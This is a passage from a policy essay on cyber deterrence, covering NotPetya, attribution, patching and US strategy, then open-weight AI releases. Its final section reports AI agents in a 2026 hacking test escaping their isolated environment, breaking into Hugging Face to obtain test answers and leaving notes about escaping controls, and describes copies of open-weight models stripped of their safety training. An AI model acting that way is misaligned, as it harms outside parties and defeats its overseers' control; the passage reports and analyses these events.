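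### Maersk's recovery

Maersk's recovery is probably the best-known case of resilience in computer security, though the company had no plan for losing all its technology at once. Shutting down the network took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), which reports a later talk by Banks. When staff checked the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office, only eight worked. The worm had also wiped out nearly every copy of Active Directory, the Windows service that records who may log on to what. Maersk still had backups of much of its data, but the index to them was on an infected server.

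One copy of Maersk's Active Directory survived, in Lagos, because a power cut had taken the office there offline before the worm arrived. Maersk flew the drive out of Nigeria and rebuilt the network from it, which Banks thinks saved as much as four weeks. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history* places the surviving copy in Ghana and concludes that luck is not a strategy. Banks recommended that companies routinely disconnect their backups from the network, as the power cut had done in Lagos, since attackers can reach any backup that stays online.

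Published accounts of the recovery time range from ten days to three months, and they seem to measure different things. iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* reports that Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, work that would normally take six months. Restoring Active Directory took nine days. Powell called that "not good enough" and thought the target should be 24 hours. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* claims that consultants helped rebuild all of Maersk's technology in five weeks. Banks said it took three months to get the business fully back online.

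Meanwhile Maersk's ships kept sailing. According to Ti Insight, Snabe said that volume fell by only 20% and that staff handled the rest by hand. Banks said that 95% of containers arrived on time. Ports let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork later, which he credited to the company's openness about what had happened. Openness also helped Maersk borrow engineers from other firms. Much of the resilience therefore came from improvisation and outsiders' goodwill, which the company had not planned, and a less important customer might not have received as much help.

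Maersk still lost hundreds of millions of dollars. CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*, which includes the company's results for the third quarter of 2017, puts the financial impact at $250–300 million. In 2025 Banks put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. No published breakdown explains the difference.

Maersk's defences and speed of recovery could not have deterred the NotPetya attack, because Russia was aiming at Ukraine and they did not affect what it hoped to gain there. The NHS was not WannaCry's specific target either. The author of a worm decides once whether to release it, and it then spreads to any machine it can reach, so one organisation's hardening hardly changes the decision. The organisation gains only its own protection. Hardening would deter the release only if it were so widespread that the worm had no useful targets left, which is another reason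 why defence is a public good.

### Blame, charges and sanctions

The American and British attributions came too late to affect the attacks. The United States took about seven months to blame North Korea for WannaCry and nearly eight to blame Russia for NotPetya, although Ukrainian officials had accused Russia almost at once. Britain's statement on NotPetya, quoted by DW, held "the Russian government, specifically the Russian military" responsible. Russia denied responsibility and called such claims "Russophobic", according to the BBC's *UK and US blame Russia for 'malicious' NotPetya cyber-attack*.

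The White House promised unspecified "international consequences". In March 2018 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Russia's security and military intelligence services and several officers, citing NotPetya among other attacks, and in October 2020 the Justice Department charged six military intelligence officers. Over WannaCry, the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, in September 2018 and two alleged colleagues in 2021, and the Treasury sanctioned Park and his employer. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and the North Koreans were no more likely to stand trial. For the people named, the penalty was mostly the loss of foreign travel and of access to Western banks, so P in the attacker's inequality was small even though q had become high by then.

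It is difficult to find any change in behaviour that these measures caused. Neither state released another worm that did comparable worldwide damage in the next several years, which is what successful deterrence would look like. But NotPetya had also reached Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, and this gave Moscow a reason for caution that did not depend on anybody's indictment. Other attacks continued:

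- In April 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team blamed the unit behind NotPetya for an attempt to cut off electricity.
- The American charges of 2020 also covered an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. Russian hackers went on to target the Paris games of 2024 and the Italian winter games of 2026, according to Risky Bulletin's *Denmark recruits hackers for offensive cyber operations*, though it does not name the unit.
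- The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.
- The security company Mandiant dealt with many cases in 2025 of North Koreans working inside foreign companies as IT staff, as Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports.

The record fits the view that the charges had no effect. It also fits a weaker effect limited to indiscriminate worms.

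Heavier penalties might not have helped much. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, model a defender who receives an alarm that is sometimes false and must choose whether to retaliate. In one equilibrium of the game, the chance of an attack is

**F·W / (A·G + F·W)**

where F is the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack, W the cost of retaliating wrongly, A the chance of an alarm when there is an attack, and G the defender's gain from retaliating correctly. With invented values of F = 0.2, W = 2, A = 0.8 and G = 0.5, the attacker attacks half the time. If better forensics cut F to 0.05, it attacks a fifth of the time. The size of the penalty does not appear in the formula. Once the penalty is large enough to matter, increasing it only lets the defender retaliate less often. The game leaves out a great deal, including the months that attribution took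 in 2017, but it supports the earlier point that certainty counts for more than severity.

### Patching and exploitation since 2017

Organisations have more flaws to fix than in 2017, and attackers often exploit them sooner. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analyses more than a billion repair records from the security company Qualys, covering flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. Each instance is one flaw on one machine. Of the instances in 2025, 35% were still open 28 days after the government listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before, and about 9% seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it held at nine days, but the number of instances had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can keep up. Qualys sells products for managing such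 repairs, but the figures do support Abbasi's account of the problem.

Clearing a flaw from a whole organisation takes longer. According to CyberScoop, Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38%, and that the median time rose from 32 days to 43. An organisation that took 43 days would have finished before WannaCry, which arrived 59 days after the patch, but many others would still have been exposed. The workload is also growing. Microsoft's monthly update for July 2026 fixed 622 flaws, three times the record set in June, according to the training institute SANS (2026), and AI tools that search for flaws will probably add more.

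Attackers, meanwhile, are exploiting flaws sooner. In 2018 they began an average of 63 days after a fix was released, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The average moved to one day before the fix in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025, so many victims had no fix to install when the attacks began. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers the year to October 2025, finds that 31% of breaches started with an exploited flaw, more than started with stolen passwords.

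Patching is still worthwhile because more attackers exploit a flaw once it is public. At least two groups exploited flaws in SharePoint before Microsoft released fixes in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. But prompt patching can no longer be the main protection against the earliest attackers. Organisations depend instead on measures that Maersk lacked in 2017, such as limits on administrators' powers and backups that an intruder cannot reach. Attackers have adapted to backups too. Kutscher reports that in 2025 ransomware groups systematically targeted backup systems and the services that control logins, so that victims had to pay or rebuild. He advises companies to separate their backups from the main login system and store them in a form that nobody can alter.

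## Proposals that keep punishment or go on the offensive

Less than three months before WannaCry, the Defense Science Board's *Cyber Deterrence* (2017) warned the Pentagon that the United States could not rely on defence alone. The report, based on a two-year study, predicted that for at least a decade Russia and China would probably be far better at attacking American critical infrastructure than the United States would be at defending it. It added that Iran, North Korea and possibly some non-state groups might acquire the means for catastrophic attacks. If the predictions about Russia and China were right, hardening the power grid could not lower p, the attacker's chance of success, far enough to deter a major power, and the United States would have to rely more on threats of punishment.

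### Better attribution and the major powers

The Board wanted to keep denial alongside punishment. It wrote that the two "are not alternatives to each other", and that the balance should depend on who might attack and how severe the attack would be. Denial works against many adversaries at once, whereas punishment needs a believable threat to something valued by the people ordering the attack. Nobody would believe a threat of massive retaliation against a nuclear power for a limited cyberattack, so the Board wanted a range of proportionate responses and a separate plan for each adversary.

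It also proposed making a small set of American cyber, nuclear and conventional strike forces secure enough to survive an all-out cyberattack. It called this set the "thin line". This hardening supports punishment, because a state can only threaten to retaliate if its weapons will still work after the first attack. In the attacker's inequality, the thin line protects r, the chance of retaliation, but does little to change p for a power company or a hospital.

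Joseph Nye saw attribution as a smaller obstacle than Lynn had. He calls it "a matter of degree" and points out that the attacker never knows how good the victim's evidence is. A government that routes its attack through foreign servers can deny responsibility, but it cannot tell whether anyone believes the denial. It may therefore overestimate q, the chance of correct identification, and an overestimate deters as much as an equally high true chance would. Private security firms also sell attribution now, which lets a government accuse an attacker without exposing its own sources.

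Nye concludes that deterrence depends on whom a state wants to deter, and from what. He gives examples from the Second World War, when threats of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing cities but did deter Hitler from using chemical weapons against Britain and the United States. Countries that could retaliate in kind did not use chemical weapons against each other, but Japan used them against the Chinese. On cyberattacks, Nye quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, who worried less about China wrecking American infrastructure than about "renegade lower-tier nation-states that have nothing to lose".

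The Board itself thought it "far from clear" that US diplomacy and sanctions had deterred anything. The United States had used them to respond to the Sony attack, China's theft of company secrets and Russia's interference in the 2016 election. The most encouraging case was China, whose president, Xi Jinping, promised in September 2015 that his country would stop stealing commercial secrets. The thefts reportedly declined afterwards but did not end.

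Attribution has improved since then, but the difficulty remains. The US government has publicly blamed China for Volt Typhoon, a campaign of intrusions into American infrastructure that looks like preparation for wartime sabotage. Yet a 2026 commentary in The Cipher Brief complains that China and Russia have repeatedly targeted that infrastructure "without a meaningful response from the United States". If so, q was high and r was close to zero. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude that the United States lacks both the defences and the credible deterrent to deal with China. The Board's decade is almost over and its forecast about defence looks correct, but the alternative it proposed has not made up for weak defences.

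A defender of denial can add that the Board's argument covers only a few attackers. The Board conceded that even certain and severe punishment might not deter terrorists, and that the United States should not expect to deter cyberattacks on its forces in a major war. It also excluded espionage, which it considered legitimate and which the United States practises extensively.

### Attackers who want something

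Glaser argues that an attacker who wants concessions must reveal itself. If so, the attribution problem is smaller, even without better forensics. Some attacks do look like messages. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for three to six hours. Nye asks whether Russia, if it was responsible, was reminding Ukraine of its vulnerability, and whether the Russian and Chinese malware reported in the American grid was meant to be found. An attacker of this kind wants the victim to guess who did it, but with enough doubt to make retaliation awkward.

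Attackers who want money also make demands, but as WannaCry showed, a demand does not reveal who made it. The attackers still need a way to collect the money, and defenders can act at that point. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to "deny financial exit" to cybercriminals and mentions the seizure of $15 billion from online scammers. A bank or cryptocurrency exchange can freeze suspicious funds before anyone has identified the holder, which lowers B, the benefit of a successful attack. This form of denial works after the break-in, though recovering the money for its owners usually takes an investigation.

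Glaser's argument is weakest for sabotage. The Stuxnet worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed more than 1,000 centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), it worked for over a year while the Iranians, unaware of the cyberattack, suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. Making a demand would have gained the attackers nothing and lost them their access.

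The choice of target sometimes reveals the attacker, as when NotPetya struck mainly Ukraine, which had one obvious enemy. Other attackers can exploit this inference. Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. North Korea had an evident motive and a record of such attacks, so a victim who inferred the attacker from motive would have blamed the wrong country.

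### Punishing when the evidence is uncertain

Baliga and colleagues ask what a defender should do when it has suspects and imperfect evidence. Their model has several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker, chosen by chance, gets an opportunity to strike and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, such as a server's location or the code's style, that implicates some suspects more than others, and decides whom to punish. The defender may miss an attack, detect one that never happened, or blame the wrong party.

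The defender wants to punish only the guilty. Suppose it gains y from punishing the real attacker and loses 1 − y from punishing an innocent one. If b is its estimate of the probability that a suspect is guilty, punishment pays when

**b·y > (1 − b)·(1 − y), which simplifies to b > 1 − y**

A defender with y = 0.3 therefore punishes only when it is more than 70% sure.

The estimate b depends on the forensic evidence and on how often each suspect attacks. As an invented example, suppose there are two suspects, A and B, and the evidence points to B after 60% of B's attacks and 20% of A's, with no false alarms.

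| How often A attacks | Probability that B is guilty when the evidence points to B | Defender's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Half as often as B | 86% | Punish B |
| As often as B | 75% | Punish B |
| Three times as often as B | 50% | Hold back |

The evidence against B is the same in every row. When A becomes more aggressive, B's attacks are easier to blame on A, so B has less to fear and more reason to attack. Baliga and colleagues prove that, in their model, if any attacker becomes more aggressive, every attacker attacks at least as often as before.

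They still see a role for punishment. A defender that can commit itself in advance should retaliate more after some kinds of attack, but it may do best to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. Evidence matters so much in the model partly because a suspect compares its gain from attacking with the *increase* in its chance of being punished, so punishment that would fall on it anyway gives it no reason to hold back. They also advise a defender to be tougher on the adversaries who are easiest to deter, for example because their attacks are easy to trace, and not automatically on the most aggressive ones.

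Under this advice, denial has to be the main defense against attackers whose work is hard to trace, since the defender will often be right not to retaliate against them. Denial can also make punishment work better against other attackers. Baliga and colleagues note that hardening may reduce what attackers gain. If it discourages A, any given attack is more likely to have come from B. In the example, cutting A's attacks from three times B's rate to the same rate would make it worthwhile to punish B again, even without better forensics.

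In the model, detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken deterrence, because alarms that fit several suspects dilute the suspicion of each. The same alarms would help a hospital isolate infected machines, so a government that cares about protection and recovery as well as deterrence should probably still want them.

Baliga and colleagues disagree with the Defense Science Board's proposal to have a plan for each adversary. In their model, a policy aimed only at China and Russia encourages other attackers, whose activity then gives China and Russia more cover. But the model assumes that the defender has a list of suspects and knows roughly how each behaves, so the defender is left with denial against an attacker nobody has heard of. It also assumes that punishing a known culprit would be worthwhile, so it leaves out the hesitation that followed Volt Typhoon.

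Blaming the wrong attacker can have serious consequences. In 1998, as the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, it traced intrusions into Pentagon computers to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

### Persistent engagement

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett reject deterrence for most of what happens in computer networks. Deterrence, whether by denial or punishment, tries to persuade an adversary not to act. But networks connect rivals all the time, intrusions take few resources, and hardly any single intrusion does enough harm to justify a war. In their view, a state that responds only after an intrusion will keep losing ground. It should instead stay in constant contact with its adversaries, looking for their operations abroad, disrupting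 them, and closing or exploiting weaknesses before its rivals can. They call this persistent engagement.

US Cyber Command, the military's organisation for operations in computer networks, adopted much of this approach in April 2018. The Pentagon's term is "defend forward", which means confronting hackers close to where they operate. The theory's proponents object to the common description of the policy as a new way to deter. In a reply that NDU Press (2023) published, they called persistent engagement "an alternative to a deterrence strategy". They accept that deterrence may work against cyberattacks as damaging as an armed attack, but think it plainly does not provide security below that level. Long campaigns might discourage some adversaries as a side effect.

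Their diagnosis fits much of the record. After 2017, Russian and North Korean hackers kept stealing, spying and sabotaging despite indictments and sanctions, but no cyberattack has led to open war between major powers. However, the record does not show that constant contact works better. In September 2026, Jason Healey and Jack Snyder reviewed eight years of the policy in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* and doubted its promise that more military hacking would make networks more stable. They accept that disruption may hurt adversaries but think it unlikely to bring long-term stability. Harknett replied the following month in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder*.

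A reply published by the libertarian Cato Institute argues for denial. It recommends sharing intelligence, repairing known weaknesses and limiting cyber operations to those that restrain rivals without escalation. It opposes pre-emptive strikes on great powers. An essay in Lawfare is more favorable to persistent engagement, but its contributors want cyber operations combined with economic, diplomatic and military tools in a national campaign. They doubt that hackers alone can improve a country's position.

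Offensive operations and hardening also conflict over software flaws. An agency that breaks into foreign networks needs unfixed flaws, while hardening requires somebody to report flaws so the manufacturer can fix them. EternalBlue probably came from an American stockpile of unreported flaws. Any flaw that Cyber Command keeps for use abroad also stays open in American hospitals and power companies that run the same software. How much this matters depends on how many flaws agencies keep, how long they keep them and whether rivals find them too, and governments do not publish this information.

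### Disrupting attacks at their source

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan extend the term denial to cover action against the attacker's own operations. An attacker needs servers, working exploits, stolen passwords and trained people. If the defender can take those away beforehand, the attack fails as surely as if a good firewall had stopped it, and the attacker has to prepare again.

The invented figures from the attacker's inequality illustrate how much disruption this would take. With poor attribution, the attacker expected a gain of 60 and a cost of 20, half of it for preparation. If the defender wrecks a share of all operations before launch, the preparation cost of each attack that goes ahead rises. That cost must rise from 10 to 50 before attacking stops being worthwhile, so the defender must wreck four out of every five operations. If hardening has already cut the chance of success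 from 60% to 40%, wrecking two out of three is enough. Disruption is therefore much more plausible as an addition to hardening than as a substitute for it.

The main attraction of denial was that it did not require attribution, but this is less clear for this kind of denial. A firewall treats every intruder alike, and it harms nobody if it blocks a harmless file. Disruption happens on somebody's computer, so the defender must at least know that the machine is part of an attack, though it may not need to know who controls it. In October 2020 Microsoft went to court to shut down servers behind TrickBot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware, and its complaint named the defendants only as "John Does". The operators set up new servers and resumed their attacks.

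A defender can interrupt an attack knowing only which machine it comes from, but wearing down an organisation requires knowledge of the organisation. Without it, the defender cannot tell which servers the group will rent next or who writes its code. Mistakes are also more serious. A server the defender breaks into may belong to a hospital in a neutral country, as Lynn feared, or to an ally's intelligence service. If it belongs to a state, the intrusion may look like the start of an attack, whatever the defender calls it. The commentary in The Cipher Brief makes the general point that shaping adversary behaviour "requires identifying who the adversary is".

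Forward operations can also supply the attribution they need, as American access to North Korean networks seems to have done in the Sony case. An agency that watches a known hacking group for years will often recognise its work and sometimes see an attack coming. This helps against established state services and large criminal gangs, which governments already know most about, but not against a newcomer who has no servers to watch until the day of the attack.

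### Whether denial deters at all

Siebens and Pytlak (2025), in *Beyond Denial*, a report for the Stimson Center, a think-tank in Washington, call defence and resilience essential but think they deter less than policymakers often assume. Malicious operations are constant and everywhere, which they take as evidence that past efforts at deterrence have failed or had severe limits. They want governments to say which acts they will punish, agree on standards of evidence, and then follow through with sanctions, indictments and other lawful measures. They see weak political resolve, not technology, as the main obstacle.

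They also explain why that resolve is often missing. Most states criminalise foreign espionage but also practise it. A government that harshly punished foreign spies would invite the same penalties for its own, so governments keep the penalties mild. This lowers both r and P, and more forensic evidence would not raise either.

Microsoft funded the work, although Siebens and Pytlak state that the conclusions are their own. The company has an interest in the question because it makes much of the software that attackers exploit, and a policy that concentrates on punishing attackers suits it better than one that makes software firms pay for flaws. The report does recommend that manufacturers build security into their products from the start, so the funding is a reason to read the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

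The argument has a weakness unrelated to Microsoft. Attacks kept growing during years of sanctions and indictments, so the same record counts against punishment at least as heavily. Most organisations had also not put the recommended defences in place, as their patching record shows, and frequent attacks on poorly defended targets do not show how attackers would respond to well-defended ones. Siebens and Pytlak also write at times as if deterrence required negative consequences for the attacker, which it does not under Snyder's definition.

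Their claim is most persuasive about attackers who don't choose particular targets. Criminals who scan the whole internet for unpatched machines lose almost nothing when one target resists, and move on to the next. Advocates of denial can accept this and still recommend the same spending because it protects systems, as long as they don't promise fewer attempted attacks.

Siebens and Pytlak also quote two goals from an American government report that followed a presidential order in 2017. The first was to keep the United States and its allies free of cyberattacks that amount to a use of force, and the second was a large and lasting reduction in lesser attacks. The first goal has largely been met for the United States itself, though nobody can prove that deterrence was the reason, and the second has not been met.

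### American policy in 2026

The White House strategy released on 6 March 2026 combines most of these proposals. Under its first pillar, "Shape Adversary Behavior", the government will use both offensive and defensive cyber operations and aims to "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach our networks". It also promises attackers consequences that are not limited to cyber operations. Other pillars cover hardening and resilience. The government will modernise federal networks, search them for intruders, protect electricity, water, hospitals and banks, and make sure they can recover quickly after an attack.

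Analysts differ on how new this is. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds precedents in earlier policy for all six pillars. It compares the first to "layered cyber deterrence", which the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up by Congress, had proposed. *Brief, Bold and Beautiful*, from the British defence think-tank RUSI, treats the emphasis on pre-emptive disruption as a major departure. The Pentagon had already moved from Lynn's emphasis on denial towards retaliation in 2015 and towards "defend forward" by 2023. The larger change in 2026 was in the role of private companies.

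The White House wants to give companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". When the strategy appeared, the Congressional Research Service listed questions it left open, including who would vet the companies, who would approve their targets and who would be liable for mistakes. In August the administration decided to let vetted companies carry out government-approved operations against foreign criminal groups, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026). Approval of each operation should reduce the risk of hitting the wrong party, but it also requires someone to attribute the attack well enough to satisfy an official. RUSI thinks private disruption might work against criminals but not against states.

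The strategy is less ambitious about hardening. The White House intends to reduce the burden of security regulation because it says defence should not become "a costly checklist". Some rules probably waste effort, but a government that relies less on regulation needs another way to correct the weak incentives that left hospitals open to WannaCry. The strategy is short and does not explain how it would do this. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration had rescinded some of its predecessor's measures for securing federal networks while pursuing the same goals.

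The strategy also does not name Russia or China, an omission that the commentary in The Cipher Brief criticizes. This makes it hard to judge by the Defense Science Board's standard for deterrence, which calls for a specific threat to what specific leaders value. The White House relies more on examples, including cyber operations that supported the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. It says that adversaries are "on notice". By early September, Defense One was reporting that hackers linked to Iran were carrying out an apparently extensive campaign to get into American water systems. The campaign is a poor test of deterrence because the bombing was not a punishment for hacking, but it does suggest that a country the United States has already attacked may feel it has little left to lose by hacking back.

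Disruption also uses people whom other operations need, and the Council on Foreign Relations doubted that Cyber Command could support a war and run the planned disruption campaigns at the same time. The Pentagon was preparing its own strategy in September, its first overarching one since 2023, with cyber operations routinely planned alongside airstrikes. AFCEA's *The Pentagon Is Working on Its Cyber Strategy and Action Plan* reports that Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary responsible for the strategy, told senators in April that its aim was the most "capable, lethal and agile cyber force in the world". She said such a force would give the president options that included deterring conflict, defending networks and defeating aggression.

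Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the companies' new role at the end of September and urged organisations to concentrate on security basics, according to *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* (Geller, 2026). Seven weeks later he was leaving the government, having lost favour after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026).

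## AI models released or leaked with no one to hold responsible

Proposals to punish, disrupt or constantly engage attackers assume that somebody intended the harm, even if nobody can identify them. AI models can cause harm that nobody intended. Someone who puts a model online may mean no harm and may not know the people who later misuse it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems without any human telling them to.

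Developers release or lose a model in the form of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. A release is unattributable when nobody can establish, confidently enough to act, who put the model into circulation or who is using it to do harm.

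### Leaked and stolen weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the anonymous forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, and the code-sharing site GitHub removed a tool that downloaded the files. By then enthusiasts were running the smaller versions on laptops. There is no public record of anyone identifying the leaker or bringing charges. That July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

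Meta had a list of suspects, since it had approved everyone with legitimate access, and it could have sued a researcher who broke the agreement. But if every researcher receives identical files, the leaked copy does not show whose it was, and a suspected researcher can say that an intruder took it. A developer could put a different hidden mark in each copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes watermarks that can survive changes to the weights, though someone willing to make the effort can remove them.

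An outsider who breaks in and steals weights commits a clearer crime, but the developer faces the usual difficulties of tracing an intruder. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself, and the developer might never find out. If the weights are posted anonymously, the developer can at least learn that they were taken.

### Copies with the safeguards removed

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable these safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Few of the people who use modified models could have made them, but as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team has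 to remove a model's safeguards only once, and then anybody can download the result.

The person who made the modified copy is often known only by a username. Few laws specifically forbid removing a model's safeguards. Doing so may break the model's licence, but licences are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used even though the licence prohibited it. Prosecutors could try to treat the modifier as an accomplice to a later crime. But according to an article in Just Security, US courts require proof that an accomplice knowingly and deliberately took part, and someone who posts a file for strangers can plausibly deny that.

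The hosting site may still have the uploader's account details, though these may be just a throwaway email address. Researchers can often trace a copy to the original model, but that identifies only the original developer. So q in the attacker's inequality can stay near zero even when everyone knows which model caused the damage.

### A known developer and unknown users

Most open-weight models have a known publisher. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss-120b under its own name. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, at more than 3 million a month, but nobody knows what the downloaders do with it.

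A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of accounts and requests, which investigators can demand. It can also withdraw a faulty version. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because people can download that model and run it themselves. Someone who runs it at home leaves records only on their own machine and can wipe them.

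A user who commits a crime with an AI model is guilty of it, but can be punished only if the police find them. Nobody has settled whether the developer is also responsible when others modify an open-weight model to do harm. Tse and colleagues cite the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 100 experts helped write, on this point. Under the European Union's code of practice, anyone who changes a model substantially enough becomes its legal provider. This is fair to the original developer, but it can transfer the provider's duties to someone anonymous.

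### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026 Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system that had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events and had reported the attack to the police, but it did not know who was behind it or whether it used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model.

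Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with their safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

The two companies worked out the connection largely by comparing what each had found. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, which nobody yet linked to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where the agents had been storing files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its breach, and its own investigation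 had also found that account and the name of an OpenAI server.

Attribution took about nine days from the start of the main intrusion, compared with seven months for WannaCry. Hugging Face's records might eventually have led its investigators to OpenAI without help, but attribution was quick because OpenAI kept its own records, examined them and came forward. A criminal running similar agents on rented machines would have done none of this. Even OpenAI did not understand at first what its agents were doing. In late May, staff noticed some of them using improvised message boards and reaching the internet. In late June, responders investigated another alert and decided that the test could continue.

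Existing law is a poor fit for the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI. The main American hacking statute requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack anyone, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil as saying that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken in, but that the law currently treats an AI agent very differently. Negligence looks like the better claim, because OpenAI chose to switch off safeguards and the test environment failed to contain the AI. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in British law, since it is unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm is, or should be, a crime.

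Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there had been no malicious intent, and decided not to sue. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), he asked instead for $100 million worth of computing and complete records of what the models had done. Others were less forgiving:

- In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls, as Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports.
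- In September a public interest law group sued, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.
- Delaware's justice department served OpenAI with a subpoena, which Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported at the start of November.
- California sued in November, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit seemed to single it out.

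OpenAI's complaint has some basis. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that Anthropic disclosed soon after OpenAI that its models had got into three organisations' systems during similar tests. In all these cases the developer is known, so q is 1. It is still uncertain whether anybody will impose a penalty (r), which depends on what courts decide a developer owes to strangers.

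### Why a takedown does not bring a model back

Governments can force a company to withdraw a hosted model. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic take its most advanced models off the market, according to an article in Lawfare. The same order applied to an open-weight model would close the official download page, but every existing copy would still work.

If 1,000 people download a model before its developer withdraws it, and each is independently 99% likely to delete it, the chance that every copy disappears is about 0.004%. One remaining copy is enough for somebody to post the model again. These numbers are invented, but Casper and colleagues also conclude that there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing copies they already have. A takedown still makes a model less convenient to obtain, which may put off people with only a passing interest in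 misusing it.

Waiting for evidence is more dangerous with published weights than with hosted models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. A government that waited too long can still stop further use of a hosted model, but not of published weights. The *Report* also warns, according to Tse and colleagues, that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up even when each release looks acceptable. Developers also cannot trace misuse of published weights to its source, so some of the evidence governments are waiting for may never appear.

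### The releaser's calculation

Hardening is much less likely to deter a releaser than an attacker. This is an inference from the attacker's inequality, which nobody has tested on real releases. The inequality needs one more term, V, for what the releaser gains from the release itself, such as customers, prestige or the satisfaction of making a technology open to all. Releasing a model is then worthwhile if

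**V + p·B > C + q·r·P**

where p is the chance that somebody uses the model to do harm successfully, and B is what that harm is worth *to the releaser*. For most releasers B is zero. The table uses invented values, with an expected cost of 20 in each case, and assumes that hardening cuts p from 0.6 to 0.2.

| Releaser | V | p·B before hardening | p·B after hardening | Net gain before | Net gain after |
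|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants harm (B = 100) | 0 | 60 | 20 | +40 | 0 |
| Wants customers (B = 0) | 50 | 0 | 0 | +30 | +30 |

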